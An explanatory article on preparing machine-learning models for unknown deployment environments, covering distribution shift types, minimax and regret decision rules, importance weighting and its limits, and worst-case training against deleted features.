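# Best-guess versus worst-case preparation for an unknown deployment environment in machine learning

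## What does it mean to prepare for an unknown environment?

Machine-learning models are trained on one body of data and then used on another. A hospital may train a classifier on last year's scans and use it on next year's patients. An engineer may train a robot's controller in a simulator and then run it on the physical machine. A model's deployment environment is the setting in which it is used. Builders seldom know this environment fully during training, and they can prepare for it in two broad ways. They can guess what it will be like and tune the model to that guess, or they can list the environments that might arise and train the model to do as well as possible in the worst of them. Statisticians worked out the main rules for such choices around 1950, and those rules apply to machine learning with little change.

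### Source, target and risk

The theory starts from two probability distributions. The source distribution, P, generates the training data. The target distribution, Q, generates the cases the model is used on after training. Each case is a pair (x, y), where x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label, the right answer for that input. Any difference between P and Q is called distribution shift.

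A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad the answer f(x) of a model f is when the right answer is y. In the plainest version the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model is its expected loss:

R(f, Q) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], where (x, y) comes from Q.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is simply the error rate. R(f, Q) is the number the builder cares about and cannot compute, for want of labelled examples from Q. The builder does have n labelled examples from P, and can compute their average loss, the empirical risk:

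(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ].

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model that makes this average as small as possible. The formula does not include Q, so a low average on the training data indicates a low risk in use only if Q is equal or close to P, which most of machine learning assumes by default. A builder who does nothing about distribution shift is therefore guessing that nothing will change. If the training set pools records from several hospitals, the builder is guessing that future patients will come from those hospitals in the same proportions.

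A wrong guess about the deployment environment can be expensive. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as controls. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, physical activity and diet. Those differences would not help with real patients, and the company lost a significant amount of money.

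### What can change

A joint distribution over inputs and labels can be factored as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and researchers classify distribution shifts by which factor changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the main kinds this way, with p for the source distribution and q for the target.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not, so p(x) p(y | x) becomes q(x) p(y | x). This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but each label still produces the same sort of input, so p(y) p(x | y) becomes q(y) p(x | y). The standard example is a disease whose symptoms stay the same from one year to the next, though many more people may be infected. In concept shift, the relation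 between input and label changes, so p(x) p(y | x) becomes p(x) q(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two newspapers that may receive the same articles but classify different ones as local news because they are in different places.

Another kind is sub-population shift, in which the proportions of the groups change but the distribution within each group stays the same, so a mixture α₁p₁ + … + αₖpₖ becomes β₁p₁ + … + βₖpₖ.

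The type of shift determines what a builder can repair and with what data. Under covariate shift, the builder can use unlabelled inputs from the target environment to see what has changed, and reweight the training examples to match. Under pure concept shift, the distribution of inputs does not change, so unlabelled data cannot reveal the shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes this as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, and argues that handling it requires a later phase of learning, possibly with new labels.

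Causal direction is only a rough guide to which kind of shift to expect. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) argues that the most common mistake in this area is naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable really is.

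### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Dive into Deep Learning shows that nobody can learn a reliable classifier without some assumption about how the training distribution P relates to the target distribution Q. In its example, the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that all "cats" become "dogs". A learner with the training data and any number of unlabelled target images could not tell this case from one in which nothing changed.

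The difficulty remains in settings much milder than a sudden flip of the labels, as a short proof in Zhao shows. Let S be a set of inputs that never occur in the source and sometimes occur in the target. Take two labelling rules that agree everywhere outside S and give opposite labels inside it. Both rules produce the same training data, so a learner that sees only that data returns the same model in either case. For each input in S, the model's prediction is wrong under one of the two rules. If 30 per cent of target inputs fall in S, the model's error rates under the two rules add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one of them must be 15 per cent or more.

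The "no free lunch" theorems describe the extreme case. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, there are k^(n−m) ways to label the rest, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that no algorithm can tell which is correct from the training data alone. With two labels and twenty unseen inputs, there are more than a million. If all of these labellings are weighted equally, every algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on the unseen inputs, the same as a coin toss (*No Free Delivery Service*, 2024). Nobody thinks all labellings are equally likely, since most of them look like noise. But an algorithm can only hope to beat a coin toss by assuming that some labellings are more likely than others, and that assumption about the world doesn't come from the training data.

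An assumption that helps in one environment will hurt in some others. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a version of this for representations, the encodings a model computes from its inputs. If an encoding is useful in some nontrivial target environment, it does worse in infinitely many others than an encoding that ignores the input.

Even a correct assumption about the deployment environment can be too weak to make learning succeed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a theorem about a family of problems in which covariate shift holds by construction. A learner that sees no target inputs fails on that family, however many labelled source examples it has, because it cannot find out where the target inputs lie. A builder who has target inputs still cannot check everything. Standard guarantees for moving a model from source to target contain a term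 for the lowest combined error that any single available model achieves on the two. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that nobody can, in general, estimate that term without labels from the target.

So the builder has to commit to something. One way to do it is to write down a candidate set, the collection of target distributions that the builder treats as possible:

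U = {Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₖ}.

The set may also be infinite, for example all distributions within some distance of P. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) calls it the robustness set; other authors call it an uncertainty or ambiguity set. If U contains every possible labelling, then for any model some candidate makes all of its answers wrong, so every model has a worst-case error of 100 per cent and worst-case error can't be used to rank them. If U is too narrow, it may leave out the shift that happens. Zhao suggests building U from things one can name, such as hospitals, regions, time periods, user groups or prompt templates.

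### Four rules for choosing a model

One more definition is needed. The regret of a model in an environment is its risk there minus the lowest risk that any available model achieves there:

Regret(f, Q) = R(f, Q) − min R(g, Q), with the minimum over all available models g.

Regret is what the builder loses by not knowing the environment in advance. If every model does badly in an environment, risk there is high, but regret may be zero.

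| Rule | Choose the model f with the lowest … |
|---|---|
| One guess Q₀ | R(f, Q₀) |
| Weighted candidates | w₁R(f, Q₁) + … + wₖR(f, Qₖ), where the weights w are probabilities |
| Worst-case risk | max over i of R(f, Qᵢ) |
| Worst-case regret | max over i of Regret(f, Qᵢ) |

The top two rules in the table are closely related. Risk is an average, so the weighted sum equals the risk under a single distribution that mixes the candidates in proportions w₁ to wₖ. A builder who weights candidates is therefore still making one guess, but a more spread-out one. The spread still matters. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) considers the advice to act as though one's best estimate were the truth, and observes that few people who followed it would buy life insurance for next year, since few expect to die so soon.

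The rule of choosing the lowest worst-case risk comes from Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*. Machine-learning researchers call it distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) when the candidate environments are probability distributions. Wald thought the rule generally reasonable when probabilities for the candidates do not exist or are unknown to the experimenter. Kostin and colleagues similarly suggest aiming at a typical target if a probabilistic model of the targets is available, and considering the hardest one if there is no further information.

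Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the model with the lowest worst-case risk also has the lowest average risk under a particular set of probabilities. These probabilities are called "least favourable" because they make the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible. A builder who minimises worst-case risk to avoid guessing probabilities therefore chooses as if they had made a pessimistic guess.

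Savage objected to the worst-case rule in this form and replaced it with one based on regret, which he called "loss" because he found "regret" too emotionally charged. In his example, a ladder may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one leaves the owner 1 unit worse off either way. Using it leaves the owner 10 units worse off if it is defective, because of injury, and 1 unit better off if it is sound. Suppose the owner can test the ladder first. Any policy of using it after a good result could leave the owner more than 1 unit worse off, since the test might miss a defect, while throwing it away never does. The worst-case rule therefore discards the ladder whatever the tests show, which makes the evidence useless. Minimizing the largest expected regret avoids this problem. Discarding a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9, so a good enough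 test brings the largest expected regret below 2 and gives the owner a reason to run it and act on the result.

The two worst-case rules agree whenever the lowest achievable risk is the same in every environment, because regret is then risk minus a constant. Wald treated problems in which a correct decision has zero loss as typical, so the rules agreed in his usual examples. They can differ in machine learning because some environments, such as those with blurred images, rare dialects or slippery floors, are harder than others even for the best available model.

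Savage acknowledged that the regret rule also has a weakness. If someone in the early 1950s is offered an even-money bet that American cars will have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970, the rule ignores everything the person knows about cars and recommends tossing a fair coin to decide. He thought the rule acceptable mainly when the maximum regret it guarantees is small compared with the losses the alternatives could bring in states one cannot dismiss. By the 1972 edition, he considered minimax rules in general to be ill-founded statistical devices.

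### Three models, three answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A builder has three finished models and thinks the target will be environment A, B or C, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. All entries are in per cent, except regret, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Error in C | Expected error | Highest error | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
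| G | 5 | 12 | 40 | 7.8 | 40 | 24 |
| M | 8 | 10 | 22 | 9.0 | 22 | 6 |
| R | 15 | 15 | 16 | 15.05 | 16 | 10 |

No model here beats another everywhere. G is best in A, M in B and R in C, so the choice depends entirely on how the builder treats the three environments. A builder who guesses A picks G, and so does one who weights the candidates: 0.80 × 5 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × 40 = 7.8. The worst-case rule picks R, whose error never exceeds 16 per cent. Regret picks M. The lowest achievable errors are 5, 10 and 16, so M's regrets are 3, 0 and 6, while G has a regret of 24 in C and R a regret of 10 in A. (Savage also allowed choices by lottery. Drawing M with probability 10/13 and R with probability 3/13 would bring the highest expected regret down to about 4.6, if anyone cared to deploy a model that way.)

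The table shows that the least favourable weights put everything on C, so the worst-case rule here picks R, the same model that a builder certain of C would pick. The builder in this example thinks A is sixteen times as likely as C, and if A happens, R makes three times as many errors as G.

Whether that is justified depends on how likely C is. If we leave out B and let c be the probability of C, the expected errors, in per cent, are 5 + 35c for G, 8 + 14c for M and 15 + c for R. M has the lowest expected error when c is between 1/7 (about 14 per cent) and 7/13 (about 54 per cent). G is best below that range, and R is best above it. At c = 0.20, A is still four times as likely as C, so a builder who trains for the single most likely environment picks G, even though its expected error is 12 per cent against 10.8 for M. A builder who knows only that c is between 0.2 and 0.5 can still choose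 M, because M is best throughout that range.

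## How is a model tuned to a guessed target, and when does that fail?

A builder who settles on one guess about the deployment environment still has only source examples to train on. The usual solution is importance weighting, which weights each source example by how common cases like it are in the guessed target.

The guess can come from several places. Often the builder has unlabelled inputs from the target, such as scans from a new hospital that no doctor has read yet. Sometimes there is only a forecast: Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, mention clinicians who expect a different gender ratio or age distribution among their patients and know little else. And sometimes the builder can afford to label a few dozen target cases. (Choosing a language model's training text to resemble its expected use is a guess of the same sort.)

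### Weighting the training loss

Suppose the shift is a covariate shift, so that only the distribution of inputs changes. Write p(x) for the density of inputs in the source and q(x) for their density in the guessed target. The importance weight of an input is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

and training minimises the weighted average

(1/n) × [ w(x₁) ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + w(xₙ) ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ].

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the short derivation that justifies this. With sums in place of integrals, the expected value of one weighted term is

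Σ p(x) p(y | x) × [ q(x) / p(x) ] × ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ q(x) p(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y) = R(f, Q).

The source density cancels, so for any fixed model, the weighted loss on source data is an unbiased estimate of the target risk, even though the builder has no labels from the target. The derivation requires that p(y | x) be the same in both environments and that every input that can occur in the target have some chance of occurring in the source.

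In an invented example, a builder has 1,000 labelled street images, 900 taken by day and 100 by night, and guesses that the deployed camera will see half of each. The builder therefore gives each day image a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If a model errs on 4 per cent of day images and 20 per cent of night images, its unweighted average error on the training set is 5.6 per cent. Its weighted average error is 0.9 × 0.556 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 × 20 = 12 per cent, which is the error rate it would have on an equal mix of day and night images.

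The correction has a price. Half of the weighted loss now rests on 100 images, so the estimate is noisier than 1,000 images would suggest. The effective sample size measures the damage:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so n_eff is 1,000,000 / 2,778 = 360. If the loss varies as much by day as by night, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over 360 images. If only 10 of the 1,000 images had been taken at night, each of those 10 would get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40.

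### Estimating the weights

Counting how often each input occurs works for day and night, but not for raw images or patient records with dozens of fields, where hardly any input occurs twice. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) directly from unlabelled inputs, without estimating q(x) and p(x) separately.

One way to estimate the weights is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, the odds it assigns to "target" for an input are the estimate of that input's weight. In the camera example, 100 source images include 10 taken at night and 100 target images include 50, so a night image comes from the target with probability 50/60. The odds are 5 to 1, and the weight is 5. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimates its weights this way.

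Least-squares importance fitting relies on a neat piece of algebra, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, set out. The aim is a function g that is close to w, in the sense that the average of (g(x) − w(x))² over the source is small. That looks hopeless, because nobody knows w. But expanding the square gives three terms. One is the source average of g², which the builder can compute. Another contains the source average of g × w, which equals the target average of g, and the builder can compute that too. The last contains only w² and does not depend on g, so it can't affect the choice. What remains to minimise is

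½ E_P[ g(x)² ] − E_Q[ g(x) ].

Another method, kernel mean matching, chooses weights so that many averages agree between the weighted source and the target. Others choose weights that bring the weighted source close to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. Kimura and Hino note that ratio estimates get much worse when the distributions are far apart. They describe a remedy: build a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimate the ratio for each small step, and multiply the results.

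Label shift needs weights for labels, q(y)/p(y), and the builder can get them without target labels by using the known mistakes of an existing classifier. Suppose 10 per cent of source patients are ill, and the classifier flags 80 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy. In the target it flags 31 per cent of patients. If π is the share of ill patients there, 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.31, so π is 30 per cent. Ill patients in the training set then get a weight of 3 and healthy ones a weight of 0.78. (With more than two labels this becomes a system of linear equations in the classifier's confusion matrix, its table of predicted against true labels.)

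### Tempering the weights

Full weights remove the bias but add noise, and with a small sample the noise can increase the error more than the bias did. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, whose work started much of this literature, proposed raising each weight to a power γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 makes every weight 1, which is ordinary training, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction.

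With γ = 0.5 in the camera example, the weights become 0.745 and 2.236. Night images then make up 25 per cent of the weighted data, compared with 10 per cent before weighting and 50 per cent in the guess. The effective sample size rises from 360 to 800. Tempering here has the same effect as guessing a target partway between the source and the original guess.

An alternative is the relative weight,

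q(x) / [ α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x) ],

which compares the target with a blend of target and source and can never exceed 1/α. Lu and colleagues see an advantage in estimating this quantity directly: a decent estimate of w, once raised to a power, is not necessarily a decent estimate of the true weight raised to that power.

The builder has to choose γ or α. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out training cases, estimates risk under the source rather than the target, so the usual fix is to weight the held-out errors as well. The weights then add noise to the estimate the builder uses to decide how much of that noise to accept. Kimura and Hino also cite experiments in which weighted estimates of risk were consistently too low.

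### Why the model class matters

Whether weighting helps depends on the model as much as on the shift. A model class is the set of functions that training can choose from, such as all straight lines. If the class contains the true relation between inputs and labels, that relation is the best choice under every distribution of inputs. Ordinary training will approach it given enough data, and weights only add noise. If the class does not contain the true relation, which statisticians call misspecification, every model in it is wrong for some inputs, and the distribution of inputs determines where errors add least to the average error.

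Wen and colleagues use the curve y = x³ − x + 1 in a toy experiment. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of about 1.0 when inputs are spread evenly from −1.5 to 2, but −0.85 when they are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. A line fitted to the wide range therefore slopes the wrong way on the narrow one. Weighting fixes this, and so would fitting a cubic.

Shimodaira showed that weighting matters for misspecified models with a fixed number of parameters. Wen and colleagues point out that almost every model of real data is misspecified, so knowing this is little help in deciding when to weight. They ask more narrowly whether a single model in the class is best under all the shifts the builder considers possible. If one is, weighting has no benefit. To check, they train one model in the ordinary way and another against the most damaging reweighting in a chosen set, then compare the two models'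 worst-case losses. A clear difference means that no single model is best under all the shifts.

They ran this check on eight public classification datasets, on car fuel-consumption data from three cities, and on survival times for 1,523 cancer patients. With linear models, the difference was significant only for the liver-disorder and car data, where weighting reduced the test loss. Where a linear model already fitted well, weighting did not significantly reduce the loss and sometimes increased it. With a more flexible model, none of the differences were significant, so a builder can often address the problem by changing the model instead of weighting the data.

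Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that even flexible models can need importance weights. They study kernel ridge regression, a method whose model class can range from straight lines to very rich sets of curves. As data accumulate, the fitted function approaches the class's best approximation of the true function on the source distribution, or on the target distribution if training uses importance weights. The two approximations coincide when the class contains the true function, but even a flexible class may not contain it. For example, the class may contain only smooth functions when the true function has a jump.

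Large neural networks come close to the case in which importance weights are unnecessary. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a deep classifier early in training but stopped mattering once the network had separated the training classes. A plausible reason is that when the loss on every training example is close to zero, so is any weighted sum of those losses.

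### What weighting has gained

Lu and colleagues tested weighting on synthetic data that suits it well. They drew 150 labelled inputs from a bell curve centred on 1 with standard deviation 0.5, and 150 unlabelled target inputs from a narrower one centred on 2 with standard deviation 0.25. Over 100 trials, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.145 on the target. Tempered weights reduced this to 0.020 and relative weights to 0.016, while a perfect model would score 0.010. Learning the weights and the model together, to limit how far errors in the weights affect training, gave 0.013.

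This result is impressive for such a large shift. The mean squared weight for these two bell curves is about 15, so full weighting reduces the 150 labelled points to an effective sample size of roughly 10. But ordinary training with a loss function that limits the influence of large errors achieved some of the gain without any guess about the target. It scored 0.076, about halfway to the perfect score.

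Results on real data have been less favourable. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) predicted birth weight from US birth records with a linear model, using 2016 records as the source and 2024 records as the target. Each of 1,000 repetitions used between 50 and 200 labelled source cases and 1,000 unlabelled target cases. The table shows how much, on average, each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

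| Labelled cases | No weights | Full weights | One exponent, by weighted cross-validation | Average over exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.100 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.234 | 0.217 |
| 150 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.105 | 0.077 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.051 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size. Tempering helped a little, and Zhang and colleagues' method, which averages the predictions of models trained with different exponents, helped most. The differences are small. At 200 cases, all four averages are below a thousandth of a squared kilogram. In their simulations with a misspecified model, skipping the weights worked well when there were few cases and the labels were noisy, and stronger correction became more worthwhile as the noise fell.

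Having many input features causes another problem, because the weights respond to every feature whose distribution changes, including those irrelevant to the label. If ten irrelevant, independent, normally distributed features each shift by one standard deviation, each multiplies the mean squared weight by e, or about 2.7. Together they multiply it by about 22,000, which reduces the effective sample size of a thousand labelled examples to less than one.

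Jiao and colleagues reduce this waste by first learning a small set of features that predict the label, then computing weights from those features alone. On a synthetic dataset called Moon, this gave 91.1 per cent accuracy. The same learned features gave 84.8 per cent without weights and 81.6 per cent with weights computed from the raw inputs, so raw-input weights were worse than none. On a blood donation dataset, raw-input weights were better than none, at 66.0 per cent compared with 63.0, but the new weights were still the most accurate at 74.4 per cent.

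The advantage did not extend to strong pretrained networks. Jiao and colleagues tested networks pretrained on the large ImageNet collection on Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources. Ordinary training beat their weighted method on three of the four targets, scoring 95.8 per cent against 85.9, 87.5 against 76.9, and 100 against 83.4, while the weighted method won on the fourth, with 100 against 91.5. These results fit the theory about model classes reasonably well, but the comparison is between whole training pipelines, and the photographs may not satisfy covariate shift.

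### Where the source is thin or empty

Weighting cannot make up for kinds of examples that are missing from the training set. Suppose 30 per cent of the deployed camera's images will show snow but no training image does. The expected weighted loss then covers only the other 70 per cent of the target, so a model could fail on every snowy image without changing the loss that training minimises. Exact weights would at least provide a warning, because they would average 0.7 instead of 1. Kernel mean matching removes even this warning, because it forces the average to be close to 1.

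If the source contains a few snowy images, the formula is valid again, but the weights are huge. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) switches to relative weights because ordinary weights can grow without limit where the training density is small. The estimation step also becomes less reliable. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), the least-squares objective described above varies greatly from one sample to the next when the weights have no upper bound.

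Weighting can still work when the weights have no upper bound. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of a source spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target with density −log(x). The weight is also −log(x), which goes to infinity as x approaches 0. But very large weights are rare enough that the mean squared weight is only 2, so the effective sample size is still about half the real one. If the source and target are instead bell curves with the same centre, and the target's variance is at least twice the source's, the mean squared weight is infinite and no effective sample size calculated from a sample can be trusted.

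Liu and colleagues assume that the average of the weights raised to some power above 2 is finite, which admits the logarithm example and excludes the bell curves. Their estimator has three steps:

1. Estimate the relative weight φ, which is at most 1/α.
2. Cut the estimate off slightly below 1/α.
3. Convert it back to an ordinary weight with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ).

The cut-off is there because, near the limit, a small change in the relative weight produces a very large change in the ordinary weight. With α = 0.5, a relative weight of 1.90 converts to an ordinary weight of 19, and one of 1.95 converts to 39. The cut-off moves closer to the limit as unlabelled data accumulate. Liu and colleagues prove that the regression model trained with these weights learns at a near-optimal rate, which earlier theory had mostly shown for weights that were bounded or known exactly. The guarantee requires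 the number of unlabelled inputs to grow as a power of the number of labelled ones. A web company with logs of its traffic can realistically meet this requirement, but a hospital that has not opened yet is much less likely to.

A blunter option is to clip every weight above some threshold. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen threshold can speed up learning. In Zhang and colleagues' birth-weight data, clipping at the 90th percentile made almost no difference, with 1.421 against 1.423 at 50 cases. (Minimax methods for covariate shift try to protect against errors in thinly covered regions, but their predictions there tend to be overcautious.)

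### When the guess is of the wrong kind

A guess can identify the right kind of shift but get its size wrong. If the camera sees 40 per cent night images instead of 50, a model tuned to an even split will probably still do well. Small errors are not always harmless, though, and a controller built on a slightly wrong estimate of its machine can become unstable. Guessing the wrong kind of shift is more dangerous, because the weights then correct for a change that did not happen and leave the real one uncorrected.

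In the disease example, when 10 per cent of patients are ill, 47 per cent of the people the classifier flags are ill. When the share of ill patients rises to 30 per cent, that figure becomes 77 per cent. A builder who notices the extra flags and assumes covariate shift will give flagged patients more weight but still assume that 47 per cent of them are ill. Even if the weights are perfectly accurate for the inputs, the predicted probabilities of illness will be far too low.

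*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that this kind of mistake can be undetectable. Its simplest pair of examples uses inputs between 0 and 1 and models that predict label 1 below some threshold and label 0 above it. For instance, the source inputs could be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1.

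Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, because that misclassifies only the top tenth of the source, so it predicts 0 for every target input. Weighted training uses only source examples above 0.9, which have label 1, so it predicts 1 for every target input. Weighting therefore cuts the error from 100 per cent to zero if the target labels are 1, as covariate shift implies, but raises it from zero to 100 per cent if they are 0. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases.

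The second case breaks the covariate-shift assumption, but a model can also fail when the assumption holds. Ben-David and colleagues give an example in which the source inputs lie on the odd multiples of some tiny step and the target inputs on the even multiples. No input occurs in both, so any labelling of the target is consistent with covariate shift, including one that gives every target input the opposite label from its neighbours in the source.

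They use constructions like this to test three common assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and a single model in the class with low error in both environments. The input distributions are similar if every region on which two models in the class could disagree has nearly the same probability under the source and the target.

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee learning without target labels? |
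|---|---|
| Covariate shift and similar inputs | No |
| Covariate shift and one model that is good in both | No |
| Similar inputs and one model that is good in both | Yes, even with ordinary training |

The negative results hold for every learning method and any amount of data. For each method, some target labelling consistent with the assumptions gives an error of at least 50 per cent with probability at least one half. The proof is similar to Zhao's argument about two labelling rules that fit the same training data. But here the rules disagree on every target input, so the learner's error rates under the two rules add up to 100 per cent.

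These examples don't contradict the derivation of the weighted loss, which requires the source to cover the target. Ben-David and colleagues note that the examples still work if every missing point is given a tiny probability in the source, which restores coverage. The weights on those points are then so large that no sample size fixed in advance is enough. The constructions are contrived, and labels in real data rarely alternate from one point to the next. But relying on this adds an assumption, roughly that similar inputs have similar labels, and in practice that assumption explains much of the success attributed to covariate shift.

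### What a few target labels add

In the threshold example, one labelled target case would be enough to decide whether to use the weights. Real problems need more than one, but perhaps not many more. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested this on US census survey records. They trained models on 20,000 people from one state and used them in another to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, has moved house in the past year, or has public health insurance. Across these three tasks, there were 7,650 pairs of source and target. Most of the loss of accuracy between states came from changes in the relation between inputs and labels, which weights on inputs cannot correct.

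Their method writes each record out as text, uses a language model to convert the text to a list of numbers, and trains a small neural network on those numbers. They then trained the network further on 32 labelled people from the target state and used another 32 to choose settings. On the insurance task, this raised the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs where the relation between inputs and labels had changed most. The network had been no better than standard methods on this task before the extra training, but afterwards it scored 2.2 points higher on those 500 pairs than XGBoost, a strong method for tabular data.

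Part of that gain might come from having target labels for choosing settings, so Zeng and colleagues also compared two ways of using 64 labels. On the insurance and house-moving tasks, training on 32 and choosing settings with the other 32 clearly beat using all 64 to choose settings. The difference was marginal on the income task.

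## How is a model trained for the worst case?

Without target data or a reliable forecast of the deployment environment, a builder cannot compute importance weights. Worst-case training needs only a set U of candidate environments, and it minimises the model's highest risk across that set.

Researchers often describe worst-case training as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a model, and the adversary then picks the candidate environment where that model does worst. The learner expects this, so it picks the model whose worst result is least bad. The adversary usually just represents the builder's ignorance of the deployment environment, though spam filters do face real opponents.

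Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the adversary's half of the game "nature's subproblem". This half is harder because a candidate set usually contains infinitely many distributions, and the worst one can change whenever the model does. Practical methods therefore use sets that allow a shortcut to finding the worst case. Optimizing for the worst case predates most of machine learning. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand, and control engineers later developed a similar approach for machines with uncertain dynamics.

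### Guarding against deleted features

Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis work out a complete example in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). They consider input features that are informative in training but later vanish, as when spammers stop using a telltale word or a few pixels of a camera die. They assume only that an adversary can set K features of each example to zero, and they train for the most damaging choice. They reject the alternative, which is to assume that features vanish at random and train for the average result, because that assumption may be wrong.

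Their starting point is the support vector machine, a classifier that gives each feature a weight and predicts label +1 or −1 from the sign of the weighted sum w·x. The product y(w·x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum over examples of [1 − y(w·x)]₊),

where [a]₊ means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is the hinge loss, which is zero only if the margin is at least 1. The other term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between the two.

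The margin is a sum with one term, y·wⱼ·xⱼ, for each feature j. Deleting a feature removes its term, so the K most damaging deletions are simply the K largest terms. If s is their sum, the worst-case hinge loss is

[1 − y(w·x) + s]₊.

In an invented example, an email has five features. Their contributions to the margin are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 in one classifier and 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0 in another, so both classifiers have a margin of 1.5 and a hinge loss of zero. If the adversary can delete one feature (K = 1), it can cut the first classifier's margin to 0.6, for a loss of 0.4, but the second's only to 1.1, for a loss of zero. Training against deletions therefore favours classifiers that spread their weight over many features.

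The learner still has to minimise over w an objective that the adversary maximises. Letting the adversary delete fractions of features, up to a total of K, doesn't make it any stronger, because whole deletions are always among its best choices. But it turns the adversary's problem into a linear program. Duality, a standard result, converts that maximisation into a minimisation with the same value, so the combined problem becomes one convex quadratic program, which ordinary solvers can handle if it is not too large. For large problems, Globerson and colleagues use an iterative method whose computation per step grows in proportion to the size of the data. In each step, an example affects the weights much as it would in ordinary training, except that its K most helpful features are blank.

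One of three tests of the robust classifier used a synthetic problem with 20 features, in which the most informative feature was deleted from test cases with increasing probability. The standard support vector machine's error rose as deletions became more likely, while the robust classifier's error, with K = 1, stayed roughly constant.

They then took 12 pairs of handwritten digits that are hard to tell apart, trained on 50 images of each digit, and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. The robust classifier lost less accuracy than the standard one. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best K was 25, which makes sense because random deletions do less harm than the worst ones. But they chose K using 200 held-out images with the same kind of damage as the test images, which gave them information about the test conditions.

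The spam experiment used data from a 2006 challenge at the ECML machine-learning conference, without any artificial deletion. The data had 4,000 training emails from one inbox, 7,500 test emails from three others, and a vocabulary of 206,908 words.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard support vector machine | 77.20% | 90.02% | 0 |
| Trained against deletions | 86.63% | 94.03% | 14 |

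The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the filter ranks a random spam email as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. The error rate fell by about two fifths, which is a large gain for a change to the training loss alone. Globerson and colleagues chose K = 14 by tuning on a separate dataset, not by worst-case reasoning, and they concede that the adversary can be too strong. If no features vanish, or if the training set is large enough, the robust classifier may do worse than the standard one, and K should be 0. Real spammers may also not know the filter's weights, whereas this adversary does.

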